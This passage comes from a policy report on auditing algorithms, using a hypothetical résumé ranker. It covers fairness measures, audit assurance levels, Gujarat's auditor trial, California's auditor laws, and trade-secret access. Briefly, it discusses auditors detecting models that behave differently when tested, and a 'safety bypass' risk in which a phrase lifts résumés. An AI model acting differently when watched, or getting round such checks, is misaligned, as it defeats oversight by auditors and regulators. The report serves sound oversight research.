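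*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in building the dataset had inflated the overall rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake hardly changed the false positive and false negative rates, but it changed the predictive values. It would therefore have affected an auditor's results more if the auditor had used predictive values, as Northpointe did.

The equation rules out exact equality, but a standard doesn't have to require that. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) cites research from 2023 in which a system could come close to satisfying several measures at once if small departures from each were allowed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) shows that equal error rates and predictive parity can both hold if people change their behaviour in response to the rule, because the base rates are then no longer fixed.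 An auditor could seldom rely on people's behaviour changing in this way.

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that passing a finite list of fairness measures never certifies that an algorithm is fair, because whenever the data for two groups differ, someone can construct another measure on which the groups come out unequal. But the theorem treats any such difference as unfairness, even a difference in relevant qualifications, and a legislator need not accept that. Bridge inspectors don't certify safety against every conceivable load either. An auditor can state which measures a system met instead of calling it "fair" without qualification.

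### Letting legislators choose, or making the vendor argue

Aviation regulators had to choose how rare a catastrophic failure must be, and a legislature can choose a measure of fairness in the same way. A legislature has a better claim than an auditor to make that choice, because it determines who is harmed by the algorithm's errors. New York City's hiring law already specifies the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. The EU's AI Act, as Sharma and Molamohammadi point out, requires bias detection without naming a measure, so a vendor can pick one that its product passes.

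This answers only part of the objection. An airliner can meet all its safety requirements at once, but a legislature that requires systems to meet one fairness measure may have to let them fail another.

In hiring, an auditor has fewer practical measures to choose from than in the courts. An employer never learns how a rejected applicant would have performed, so the auditor cannot count the good candidates the ranker wrongly turned down, although applicants care most about that error. Selection rates can be compared without this information, and Chouldechova considers them well suited to employment. However, a vendor could easily equalise them in a bad way, such as by moving women up the list at random.

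A regulator could instead require the vendor to make the argument for its own system, as makers do in a safety case. Safety cases began in the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and the maker keeps each one up to date from the start of development until the system goes out of service. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) treats the safety case as one kind of assurance case, a format that also works for other properties, which could include fairness.

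*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes several forms of argument that the invented vendor could adapt. The vendor could make a comparative argument that the ranker treats women no worse than recruiters did before, which is a weak standard if those recruiters discriminated. It could make a threshold argument by showing that the estimated disadvantage to women stays below a stated limit. It could also make a guideline argument by showing that it followed a recognised framework, but the auditor would then have to ask whether following the framework prevents discrimination.

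Because the vendor writes the case, the vendor will tend to feature the measures that make its product look good. It would probably be better for the law to set one measure that every ranker must pass, and for the vendor to explain in its case how the ranker does on the others.

### How much confidence to buy

The client must also decide how sure the auditor needs to be. Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels in January 2026. The levels describe confidence in the auditor's conclusion and don't grade the company, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

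| Level | Duration | What the auditor does | What a reader can rely on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Tests versions of one system from outside; reads some internal documents and interviews key staff | The auditor found no glaring problem, but took much of the company's account on trust |
| 2, moderate | Months or longer | Sees some of the internals; repeats a sample of the company's tests; interviews staff across departments | Carelessness and cherry-picked results would probably have come to light in the areas examined |
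| 3, high | Several years | Has full access to internals; monitors continuously; may examine anything | The conclusion is very likely true, unless the company practised sophisticated deception |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Adds tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections and separate audit teams | The conclusion should hold even if the company tries hard to cheat |

Volkswagen's test-detecting software would probably have passed a level 1 audit, because auditors at that level cannot expect to detect deliberate concealment. At level 2, auditors look for models that behave differently when tested, and confirm that the model tested is the one in use. Higher-level audits also tend to cover more, from one system at level 1 to all the company's activities at level 3.

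Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that level 1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, level 2 $1 million or more, and levels 3 and 4 several million a year. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for the most capable general-purpose AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Only level 1 was achievable when they wrote. They expected level 2 to become feasible by mid-2026 and thought levels 3 and 4 possible in 2027, if investment began soon.

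The levels were not designed for hiring software, but the ranker's auditor can use them. At the prices given for these levels, a level 1 audit of each of the 400 deployments would cost at least $120 million. A résumé ranker is simpler and should cost much less to audit, but the client would still do well to pay for more confidence in the shared product than in each deployment.

### A scope statement for the résumé ranker

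A client and an auditor could agree the following terms for the invented ranker. The numerical limits are illustrative.

1. The auditor will examine the December 2026 release of the ranker, including its parser, its scoring model and the software that sorts applicants.
2. The auditor will examine this release as two employers use it, a hospital hiring nurses and a haulage firm hiring drivers, with the criteria and cut-offs that each has in force when the audit starts.
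3. At the vendor, the auditor will examine only how staff test each release for bias and what they do when a test fails.
4. The audit does not cover the other 398 employers, the vendor's other products, interviews or final hiring decisions.
5. Requirement A applies to each employer. Among applicants who meet the vacancy's written requirements, the share of women above the cut-off must be at least 80% of the share of men, and the share of men at least 80% of the share of women.
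6. Requirement B applies to the product. A career break of up to two years must not lower an applicant's score by more than one point in 100 if total experience and qualifications stay the same.
7. The auditor will not compare error rates, because neither employer knows how rejected applicants would have performed.
8. The auditor will aim for moderate assurance on the product and limited assurance on each employer's use of it.
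9. The auditor will report a pass or a fail on requirement A for each employer separately, and on requirement B for the product.
10. The verdict applies only to this release and these settings.

The hospital in the earlier example would fail requirement A. All 200 applicants have the required five years' experience, but 70% of the women and 95% of the men get through, so the women's rate is only 74% of the men's. The product could still pass requirement B, because the fault concerns part-time work, not career breaks. A client who had written down only requirement B would have received a clean report.

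## Choosing, paying and supervising the auditor

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis written for California's legislators, quotes at length a June 2026 proposal by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. He proposed that governments model AI regulation on agencies like the FAA and require "a qualified third party" to test the most capable models. Under the FAA's system, however, the aircraft's maker, rather than a third party, runs most of the tests, and the government decides whether to certify the design.

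### Who inspects, who pays and who decides

| | Who inspects | Who pays | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges (US) | State staff, or engineering firms under contract | Mostly taxpayers | The state can restrict traffic or close the bridge; the owner decides on repairs |
| Cars (EU) | A laboratory that the national authority has designated, or the authority itself | The maker | The national authority, before sale |
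| Cars (US) | The maker; the government tests some cars already on sale | The maker for its own tests, taxpayers for the government's | The maker, before sale; the government can order a recall afterwards |
| Aircraft (US) | The maker's staff, some of whom act for the FAA, and the FAA's own staff | The maker for its staff, taxpayers for the FAA's | The FAA, before the aircraft enters service |

No company in these regimes hires a private firm whose verdict is final. European type approval comes closest, but a national authority still signs the certificate. In American aviation, many of the people who check the manufacturer's work are its own employees, as they were at Boeing.

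Bridge inspection and aircraft certification only partly support the common argument that algorithms need independent auditors. In both, a government has power over the result, but the inspectors are often less independent than the argument implies. Bias audits of hiring software are usually arranged more like company financial audits, with the vendor or employer choosing and paying a private firm.

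### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat provide the best evidence on how an audit is affected when the audited company hires the auditor. Since 1996, a scheme set up by the state's High Court has required factories with high potential for pollution to submit an audit every year. The factory hires a private firm, which visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the factory and the state pollution board.

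As safeguards, the court required members of each four-person audit team to have degrees in specified subjects and the team to renew its certification every two years. No team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. A firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification.

Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told researchers that the audits were unreliable. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

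The researchers and the pollution board ran a trial in 2009 and 2010 with 473 plants in the regions around Gujarat's two largest cities. They chose 233 plants at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system changed four things:

- **Choice.** The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- **Payment.** A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
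- **Re-checks.** Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that this might happen but not where.
- **Bonuses.** In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges' readings. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

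Late in the second year, the colleges also made unannounced checks at some plants under the old system. At those plants, 29% of audit readings were false passes, in which the auditor reported pollution within the legal limit when it was above it. Many of the reported figures were just under the limit. Under the new system, false passes were 23 percentage points less common, at roughly 6%.

About six months after the last audit visits, plants under the new system were also emitting less pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk from an honest report because the board kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

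Nine audit firms worked under both systems at once in the first year, and fifteen did in the second. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems, they found more truthful reports under the new one, so the improvement did not come just from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The higher fee alone can't explain the result either. The researchers estimated that honest work cost a firm about 26,000 rupees more per audit than it had been spending, while the average fee rose by only 21,000, so a typical firm would have earned more by taking the larger fee and continuing to invent readings.

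The trial can't show which change mattered most, because the plants got all of them together. Duflo and colleagues argue that each change depends on the others. Without re-checks, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor. If plants could choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business, even with re-checks. They also have some evidence, though not from the random assignment, that the bonuses improved accuracy further.

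The new system did not get more plants to file audits. About three in ten filed none under either system. The money for the audits came from a fund raised for the study, so it remains unknown whether factories would accept a levy.

Research on credit ratings fits the Gujarat results. One study that Duflo and colleagues cite compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

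### The dam at Brumadinho

On 25 January 2019 a dam holding back waste from an iron mine collapsed near Brumadinho, in south-eastern Brazil. The Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, had certified the dam as stable the year before. Its client was Vale, the mine's owner. Abendzeitung's *Münchner Prozess um Dammbruch mit 270 Toten geht weiter* (2026) puts the death toll at 270, while *Schadenersatzprozess gegen TÜV-Süd wegen Staudammbruch geht weiter* puts it at 272, including two unborn children.

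Brazilian prosecutors charged employees of both companies with homicide in January 2020 and alleged that Vale had replaced an earlier firm that would not declare the dam stable. If so, Vale shopped for a lenient auditor, as the Gujarat factories could under the old system.

TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility for the Brumadinho dam collapse. About 1,500 survivors and relatives are claiming some €600 million in damages in Munich, where the company has its headquarters, and the case has gone on for more than five years. The court scheduled new hearings for 2, 3 and 10 December 2026, according to *Brumadinho-Dammbruch*, a press release from the human-rights group ECCHR. In the same release, ECCHR complained that Munich's prosecutors had still not charged anyone. Nascimento (2026) reported in *Engenheiros que atestaram estabilidade de barragem da Vale em Brumadinho serão ouvidos* that the court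 planned to hear the engineers who certified the dam. One open question is what a TÜV SÜD engineer knew about the dam.

Until courts establish that, Brumadinho is weaker evidence than the Gujarat trial that payment by the client corrupts audits. It is better evidence about liability, because TÜV SÜD certified the dam even though it had a reputation to lose and faced enormous claims if it was wrong. Nearly eight years later the claimants are still in court, and a threat that distant may not have much influence on an engineer whose client wants a signature this month.

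### How far this applies to algorithms

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not hold in other industries or countries, but algorithm auditors face much the same incentive. If the vendor of the hypothetical résumé ranker picks its auditor each year, an auditor that fails the ranker can expect to lose the contract, and other vendors will hear about it.

Re-checks should work better for software than for factories. A factory's pollution can change between an auditor's visit and a re-check ten days later, so the two results can differ without either auditor being at fault. If the vendor keeps an exact copy of the ranker and of the test résumés, a second auditor can repeat a test on the same system months later, and any unexplained difference will usually be due to one of the auditors.

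Bonuses for accuracy are harder to copy. The Gujarat scheme needed a true reading to score each auditor against, and an instrument could supply one. Auditors who check for a minimum ratio between women's and men's selection rates can be scored in a similar way, because two auditors with the same data should get the same number. But when an auditor has to judge whether a vendor's safety case is convincing, nobody has a true reading. A bonus for agreeing with a second auditor would reward auditors for guessing what the second one will think.

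Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme that could get around this for some faults. The person commissioning the work secretly changes something and sees whether the agent reports it. They didn't need to try it because pollution varies by itself. With software, it would be easy to plant a fault, as in a blind comparison of auditors, and pay a bonus to those who find it.

Two other conditions in Gujarat may not hold for algorithms. Dozens of certified firms (42 in the first year) could do the same standard job, so it made little difference which one a plant was assigned. The board could also order a plant's electricity cut off. An honest audit of the ranker might change nothing if nobody has the power to act on it.

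### When governments do the checking themselves

Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes that governments use now. Eight are American and cover aircraft, radio devices, medical software, company accounts, financial securities, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, in the power grid and at government contractors. The ninth is the EU's auditing of large online platforms. For each regime, the researchers asked who designs the audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it.

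Researchers have found that public bodies do more of the auditing themselves when the auditor must handle sensitive information, when checking is expensive, when the risks are poorly understood, when a failure would badly harm outsiders, and when a few companies dominate the market. Public bodies do the most in aviation and the least for radio devices, where private auditors collect and judge the security evidence and the government judges only the auditors.

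When these conditions are weak, Stein and colleagues would assign the work on grounds of efficiency, to whoever already has the staff, skills and access. For advanced AI, they recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests, especially those that require access to a model's internals. Private firms would check companies' governance and security and run tests from outside, under public supervision. A large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees for the public share of this work, funded by taxes and industry fees.

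This pattern describes what governments do, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't measure whether it works. Aviation fits the pattern well, but the FAA still failed to understand the software on the 737 MAX. Some of the measurements are also rough, such as using the number of Google News results to gauge public concern about an industry's risks.

The case for private auditors is mostly practical. A private firm can hire quickly, specialise in one kind of system, and offer salaries closer to those at AI companies than the civil service can. The Special Committee that reviewed the FAA defended delegation on similar grounds.

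These arguments support using private staff, but they don't require the auditee to choose or pay them. The Gujarat trial used the same private firms as before and changed only the terms on which they worked. A government could likewise change the terms for private auditors of hiring software without employing testers itself. The invented ranker would suit this arrangement because its failures harm many people but are unlikely to be catastrophic, and many vendors sell similar products.

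An auditor can depend on a company's money even without charging it an ordinary fee. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reported that the inquiry used about $400,000 of computing credits paid for by OpenAI. That is within the range that Brundage and colleagues estimate for an entire basic audit of an AI developer. An investigator that can't afford to run the tests itself depends on the company's goodwill for the next inquiry, though the credits are not evidence that METR went easy on anyone.

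Anthropic's policy framework, as summarised by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, suggests paying evaluators from government money or a common fund so that they stay financially independent of any one developer. This resembles the central fund in Gujarat, except that developers would still hire their own evaluators.

### Qualifications, other business, rotation and oversight

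Most proposals for regulating auditors don't change who chooses and pays them, but add rules about the auditor, most often qualification requirements. An auditor of the ranker needs to know statistics, employment law and how the software works. Few individuals know all three, so it makes sense to set requirements for the team as a whole. Such requirements keep out people who couldn't find a fault, but do little about auditors who find one and have a reason not to report it, as Gujarat's certified auditors had.

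Limits on an auditor's other business with a client reduce the temptation to overlook faults in order to keep that business. For example, a firm might earn $50,000 from an audit and $500,000 from advising the same client. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 restricts the other services that accountants can sell to companies they audit. Likewise, a firm that helped the vendor remove bias from its ranker should not audit the ranker, because it would be judging its own work.

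Rotation forces the auditee to change auditors after a fixed period. A new auditor has no old friendships at the company and no earlier verdict to defend, but must spend time learning how the system works. Three former heads of the US securities regulator argued for compulsory rotation when Congress was reforming company audits in 2002, but Congress did not adopt it. Gujarat's three-year limit didn't prevent widespread false reporting. Rotation probably helps little if the auditee picks the successor, because the auditee can look for a lenient auditor at each change.

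An oversight board checks auditors' work. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created one for accountants, a non-profit corporation that decides who may audit listed companies, investigates auditors' work and can fine them. Of the usual tools, an oversight board is the most similar to the re-checks in Gujarat, provided that it picks audits to examine at random. A board that waits for complaints will miss most lenient audits, because a company that received a clean report doesn't want to complain and outsiders rarely see the evidence.

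### California's two laws

California chose a register and a system of official designation. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the two laws that established them, AB 1405 and SB 813, on 9 September 2026.

AB 1405, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up the register by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered" AI audit without registering. An audit is covered if it assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs in order to comply with state law. An auditor who only ran résumés through the ranker and counted who got through might fall outside that definition.

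Registered auditors must disclose the standards they apply and keep their evidence for ten years. Their reports must describe any important gaps in the information or access they had. They may not audit systems they helped to design or run, or assign anyone to an audit who held a position of responsibility in the audited area of the company within the past year. An individual auditor may not seek a job with the company during the audit, but may do so once it ends. An earlier version of the bill would have banned taking such a job for a year afterwards, but the legislature dropped that rule.

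Anyone can report misconduct, and auditors must not punish employees who do. The agency can remove an auditor from the register after giving the auditor a chance to respond. Licensed accountants can meet many of the requirements by following their own profession's rules, and their existing board handles complaints against them.

SB 813 adds a higher status, the "independent verification organization". By 1 January 2028 the agency must publish criteria for designating these organisations and procedures for suspending them. The statute, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets them accept payment at market rates from the company they assess, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. They must report every year on their methods and on any changes in funding that affect their independence.

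Neither law requires any company to undergo an audit, although Fox-Sowell (2026), in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, refers to "new audit requirements". SB 813 explicitly rules out such a requirement, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the bill's approach voluntary. A company may still want an audit, because a court hearing a claim that its AI caused harm can consider the audit, though the audit doesn't settle the case.

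Compared with Gujarat, California has adopted safeguards much like those that were already failing there before the trial:

| | Gujarat before the trial | Gujarat's new system | California's laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The factory | A random draw | Left open, so normally the company |
| Who pays | The factory | A central fund, at a fixed rate | The company may pay, at a reasonable rate |
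| Qualifications | Specified degrees; certification every two years | The same | The team must have the necessary skills |
| Rotation | After three years | A new allocation each year | None |
| Routine re-checks | Hardly any | 20% of readings | None; the agency may investigate complaints |
| Bonus for accuracy | No | Yes, in the second year | No |

The agency can add professional standards by regulation, so it could still introduce re-checks, but it would need staff to run them. It estimated that the programme in the 2025 version of AB 1405 would cost $5 million to $10 million a year (Senate Committee on Appropriations, *AB 1405*, 2025). If 50 auditors registered and their fees covered the full cost, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year, which would drive out small firms.

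Supporters mostly defended the laws as a foundation to build on. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, argued that there were no reliable standards for who was qualified to test advanced AI. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy called AB 1405's requirements "very basic" and wanted stronger ones to follow. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition expects AI auditors to act like financial accounting firms. In the United States, however, a board oversees accountants and examines their work without waiting for a complaint.

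The industry's objections changed the bill. SB 813 originally set up a seven-member commission to write safety standards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI, and the final law has working groups instead. TechNet, a trade association, feared that companies would face conflicting rules in different states, and pointed to similar plans in Ohio and Connecticut. That objection still applies, but it is weaker because companies can ignore the law.

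Business groups also opposed AB 1405, arguing that the AI auditing profession was "virtually non-existent" and had no common procedures or rules of conduct. The legislature's analysts answered that New York City's hiring law had already brought several auditing firms into business. The groups' objection is a fair argument against making audits compulsory at once, but an odd one against a law that sets rules of conduct for auditors. *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026) reported in October that lawmakers were still learning about the pitfalls of relying on AI evaluators.

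Illinois has made annual audits compulsory for the largest AI developers, but each developer hires its own auditor. Developers would also hire their auditors under a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, but a federal centre would license the auditors, receive their results and revoke the licences of those who broke the rules.

### Paying for an audit of the résumé ranker

None of these laws would stop the invented vendor from organising its audit on better terms. Each of the 400 employers it serves could pay $1,000 a year into a fund, raising $400,000 a year. A manager with no stake in the vendor would draw an auditor by lot from a short list of qualified firms and sign a two-year contract that the vendor could not cancel. The manager would also pay a second firm to repeat a fifth of the tests, without telling the auditor which ones.

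The hard part is finding someone to manage the auditor. A regulator would be the natural choice, but few regulators have the responsibility or the budget. The employers could appoint someone, and they have more reason than the vendor to want faults found before they renew their contracts. But they also have a reason to prefer a clean report, because rejected applicants could use a bad one to sue them.

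## Getting access to a system protected by trade secrets

An auditor chosen by lot and paid from a common fund still needs access to the system. The vendor of the invented résumé ranker could provide a login and a user manual but refuse to show anyone its scoring model, training data or own test results because they are trade secrets. Courts and regulators have handled such refusals for decades, often by letting a few people see the secret on condition that they keep it. This leaves open who those people should be and what they may tell everyone else.

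### What a trade secret is

Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information is a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it has economic value because people who could profit from it don't know it and can't easily discover it. An EU directive from the same year uses nearly the same test. A program's source code, a model's weights and the list of factors behind a score can all qualify. The protection has no fixed term, but it is narrower than a patent's because anyone may use the same method after discovering it independently or by taking apart a product they bought lawfully.

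The owner of a trade secret can show it to an inspector who has promised confidentiality without losing protection, and can sue if the inspector leaks it. Publishing the secret ends the protection for good, because competitors can then use it. The US Supreme Court relied on this difference in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about research data that a pesticide maker had to give the EPA. The government could demand the data as a condition of approving the product, but it might owe the company compensation if it had promised confidentiality and then disclosed the data.

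A vendor's trade secrets are a good reason to keep an auditor's inspection confidential, but the vendor needs some other reason to refuse a confidential inspection.

### The companies' case for refusing

Software is unusually easy to steal. If a rival obtained the ranker's weights, within an afternoon it would have an equally good copy of what the vendor spent years building. A promise of confidentiality is an imperfect defence because an auditor may later work for a competitor and can't forget which methods succeeded, and the vendor would struggle to prove where the competitor's new idea came from.

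Even access limited to sending a model inputs and reading its outputs carries some risk. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, cite research in which people with only this access inferred features of a model's design, extracted training data, copied its abilities into another model or defeated its safeguards.

Each auditor also gives thieves another way in, and an auditor that serves several companies is an attractive target. In an August security update, the evaluator METR (2026) reported two incidents from earlier that year. In March, attackers stole a key for using public AI models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it considered both incidents near misses.

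The vendor may not have the right to share the data. Applicants sent their résumés to an employer to get a job, and a résumé can reveal an illness, a religion or a home address. Contracts with the 400 employers and privacy law in many countries limit what the vendor may share. Finally, if everyone knew how the ranker scored résumés, applicants could write theirs to suit it, and employers would learn less from the scores.

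The risks of copying and gaming are strong reasons not to publish a system, but weaker reasons to refuse an inspector who is bound to confidentiality. Companies are right to worry about security and personal data even with an inspector, since damages cannot make a leaked model secret again. But these concerns mainly affect how the inspector works. A vendor that already lets its own contractors handle the same files will struggle to argue that no outsider could do so safely.

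### Wexler's argument about defendants

The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler made the best-known argument against trade-secret claims of this kind in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (Stanford Law Review, 2018). She wrote about criminal cases in which software makers refused to let the accused see how a program had produced evidence against them. In *People v. Chubbs* (2015), a California appeals court allowed the maker of a DNA-analysis program to withhold its source code from a man charged with murder. Wexler thought this was probably the first time an American court had upheld a trade-secret privilege in a criminal case.

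Wexler argues that trade-secret law is meant to stop business rivals from taking what they haven't earned, and a criminal defendant is hardly ever a rival. Instead of refusing access outright, courts can issue a protective order, which lets named people examine evidence for one case and punishes them if they use it for anything else. Judges routinely make these orders in lawsuits between direct competitors, where the temptation to misuse a secret is greatest. It makes little sense for someone facing prison to get less access than a company suing a rival over money. Wexler concludes that courts should not recognise a trade-secret privilege in criminal cases and should rely on protective orders instead.

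The person who reads the code is usually an expert witness with a career to lose. This counters an objection a software maker could raise, that fines deter a defendant without assets less than a company with assets.

Rejected job applicants have much weaker rights than criminal defendants, so half of Wexler's case doesn't apply to the hypothetical ranker. The argument about protective orders still applies, because someone bound by such an order poses little risk to the trade secret, whatever the other side has at stake.

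### Four courts and four answers

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing the police and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors had also linked him to a drive-by shooting, in which he denied taking part. The judge mentioned his high scores on COMPAS, the tool ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about, and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis objected that he could not check a score whose formula was secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him, reasoning that he could check the answers and public records used to produce the score. The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores but not to let them determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required the reports that give judges these scores to warn them that the tool's maker has not disclosed how it weighs the factors.

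Nobody in the Loomis case examined the COMPAS formula. One justice wrote separately that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. The ruling is also narrower than its fame suggests, because the sentencing judge had said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score.

Houston's school district used a program called EVAAS to estimate how much each teacher improved pupils' test results, and dismissed teachers with low scores. The maker, SAS, kept the code secret. Teachers could not reproduce their scores, and the district did not check them. The district also would not promptly correct a known error, because recalculating one teacher's score could change everyone else's. In 2017 a federal judge allowed the teachers to go to trial on their claim that this denied them a fair procedure. If a secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, he wrote,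 the remedy is to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". The district settled that October and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores that nobody could verify. The judge had made no final ruling, and his reasoning covers only public employees with a legal claim to their jobs.

In *State v. Pickett* (2021), the secret was the source code of TrueAllele, the DNA program also used in the Chubbs case. New Jersey prosecutors had used the program to link Corey Pickett, who was charged with murder, to mixed traces of DNA on a gun and a ski mask. The maker offered to show the code to the defence's expert, who could take only handwritten notes and would owe $1 million if anything leaked. The program's creator also argued that reading its roughly 170,000 lines, at ten lines an hour, would take eight and a half years. The appeals court ordered the state to provide the code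 and related documents under a suitable protective order, so that the defence could challenge the program's reliability before trial. This ruling is the closest of the four to Wexler's proposal, but it binds only New Jersey courts, and a defendant there still has to show a specific need for the code.

A mobile operator in Austria refused a customer, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her a poor credit risk. When she asked how the rating was produced, Dun & Bradstreet cited trade secrecy. In case C-203/22 (February 2025), the EU Court of Justice decided that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result. If the company considers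 some of the information secret, it must give that part to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the customer may see. A member state may not decide this in advance with a rule, as Austria had, that trade secrets normally take precedence.

None of these courts made a company publish its algorithm. In Wisconsin nobody saw it, in Houston the buyer stopped using it, in New Jersey an expert bound to secrecy could read it, and in the European case an official weighs the secret against the customer's rights. The three American cases rest on limits to government power, so an American rejected by a private employer because of the invented ranker's ranking could not rely on them. The European judgment binds private companies, but it only gives a person an explanation of an individual decision. An explanation of why the ranker rejected one woman would not show her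 whether it rejects women more often than men.

### Aviation's answer, and the documents passengers could not read

Aircraft makers cannot use trade secrecy to keep data from the FAA, because they need its certificate before they can sell an aircraft, and the agency can withhold the certificate until it has the data. In return, the agency keeps the data confidential. A federal official who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority commits a crime and must be dismissed. The public can request documents under the Freedom of Information Act, but its fourth exemption covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Since a 2019 Supreme Court ruling, an agency can withhold such information without showing that its release would do the company substantial competitive harm.

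Flyers Rights, an American passengers' group, ran into that exemption after the two 737 MAX crashes. It asked the FAA for the documents on Boeing's proposed repairs so that its own experts could judge whether the aircraft was fit to return to service. The FAA released papers with much of the technical content blacked out. Flyers Rights sued, pointing out that officials and Boeing executives had publicly promised transparency. In 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the FAA. Boeing customarily kept such material private, and the FAA had assured it of confidentiality. The court held that general promises of openness did not cancel that assurance. The exemption also covered any FAA comments that would reveal what Boeing had submitted.

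The arrangement lets the FAA see failure analyses and unflattering test results that a maker such as Boeing would not willingly file if a rival such as Airbus could read them. A serious drawback is that nobody outside the agency can check its judgment, and in this case the FAA had just misjudged the same aircraft. Congressional staff eventually collected many of the records, but only after the second crash and with the powers of Congress behind them.

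As a compromise, the FAA could in principle have let a few independent experts read the full papers under a duty of confidentiality and publish their conclusions. The court could not order that, because the Freedom of Information Act governs public release. In practice, a document that an agency gives to one requester is available to any other.

For high-risk systems, which include hiring software, the EU's AI Act gives regulators a legal right of access, like the FAA's in aviation. National authorities may demand the source code if they need it to judge compliance and other tests have not settled the question, but they must keep what they see confidential. A private auditor has no such right and has to get access by contract.

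### A list of things that can go wrong

Contracts for access tend to start from the company's fears, so it helps to separate those fears into specific risks. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence research institute, published a framework for this in May 2026. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) names seven security risks and considers each under six kinds of access, from sending a model queries to working with its internals, its training data or the computers it runs on. It rates the severity of each combination and lists technical, procedural or contractual precautions for each risk, with the developer, the evaluator or both responsible for them.

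They wrote for developers of the most advanced AI, but the seven risks fit the invented ranker well enough. The examples and precautions below apply their list to it:

| Risk | How it could arise in an audit of the ranker | A precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | A thief copies the weights from the auditor's laptop | The weights stay on the vendor's computers |
| Capability reconstruction | A rival trains its own ranker on scores collected for the audit | The auditor may use the scores only for the audit and must encrypt them |
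| Model manipulation | The auditor changes a setting in the live product by accident | The auditor works on a separate copy |
| Safety bypass | Word gets out that a certain phrase lifts any résumé to the top | The auditor tells the vendor first and allows time for a repair |
| Accidental exposure | The auditor emails real applicants' details to the wrong person | The employer removes names and addresses beforehand |
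| Credential compromise | A thief obtains the auditor's password | Logging in also requires a physical key |
| Access persistence | The auditor's login still works a year later | The login expires on a fixed date |

Most of these precautions are inexpensive, and only the first restricts what the auditor can do. If a vendor cites "security" in general, it is fair to ask which of the seven it means.

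The severity ratings deserve less trust than the list because they came from three workshops and consultations with 39 experts, and nobody has measured how often such leaks happen. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and say the list is incomplete. Google supported the project, though they state that the views are not necessarily Google's. The framework doesn't cover access by regulators, although regulators have the strongest claim to access.

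### Promises, rooms and redactions

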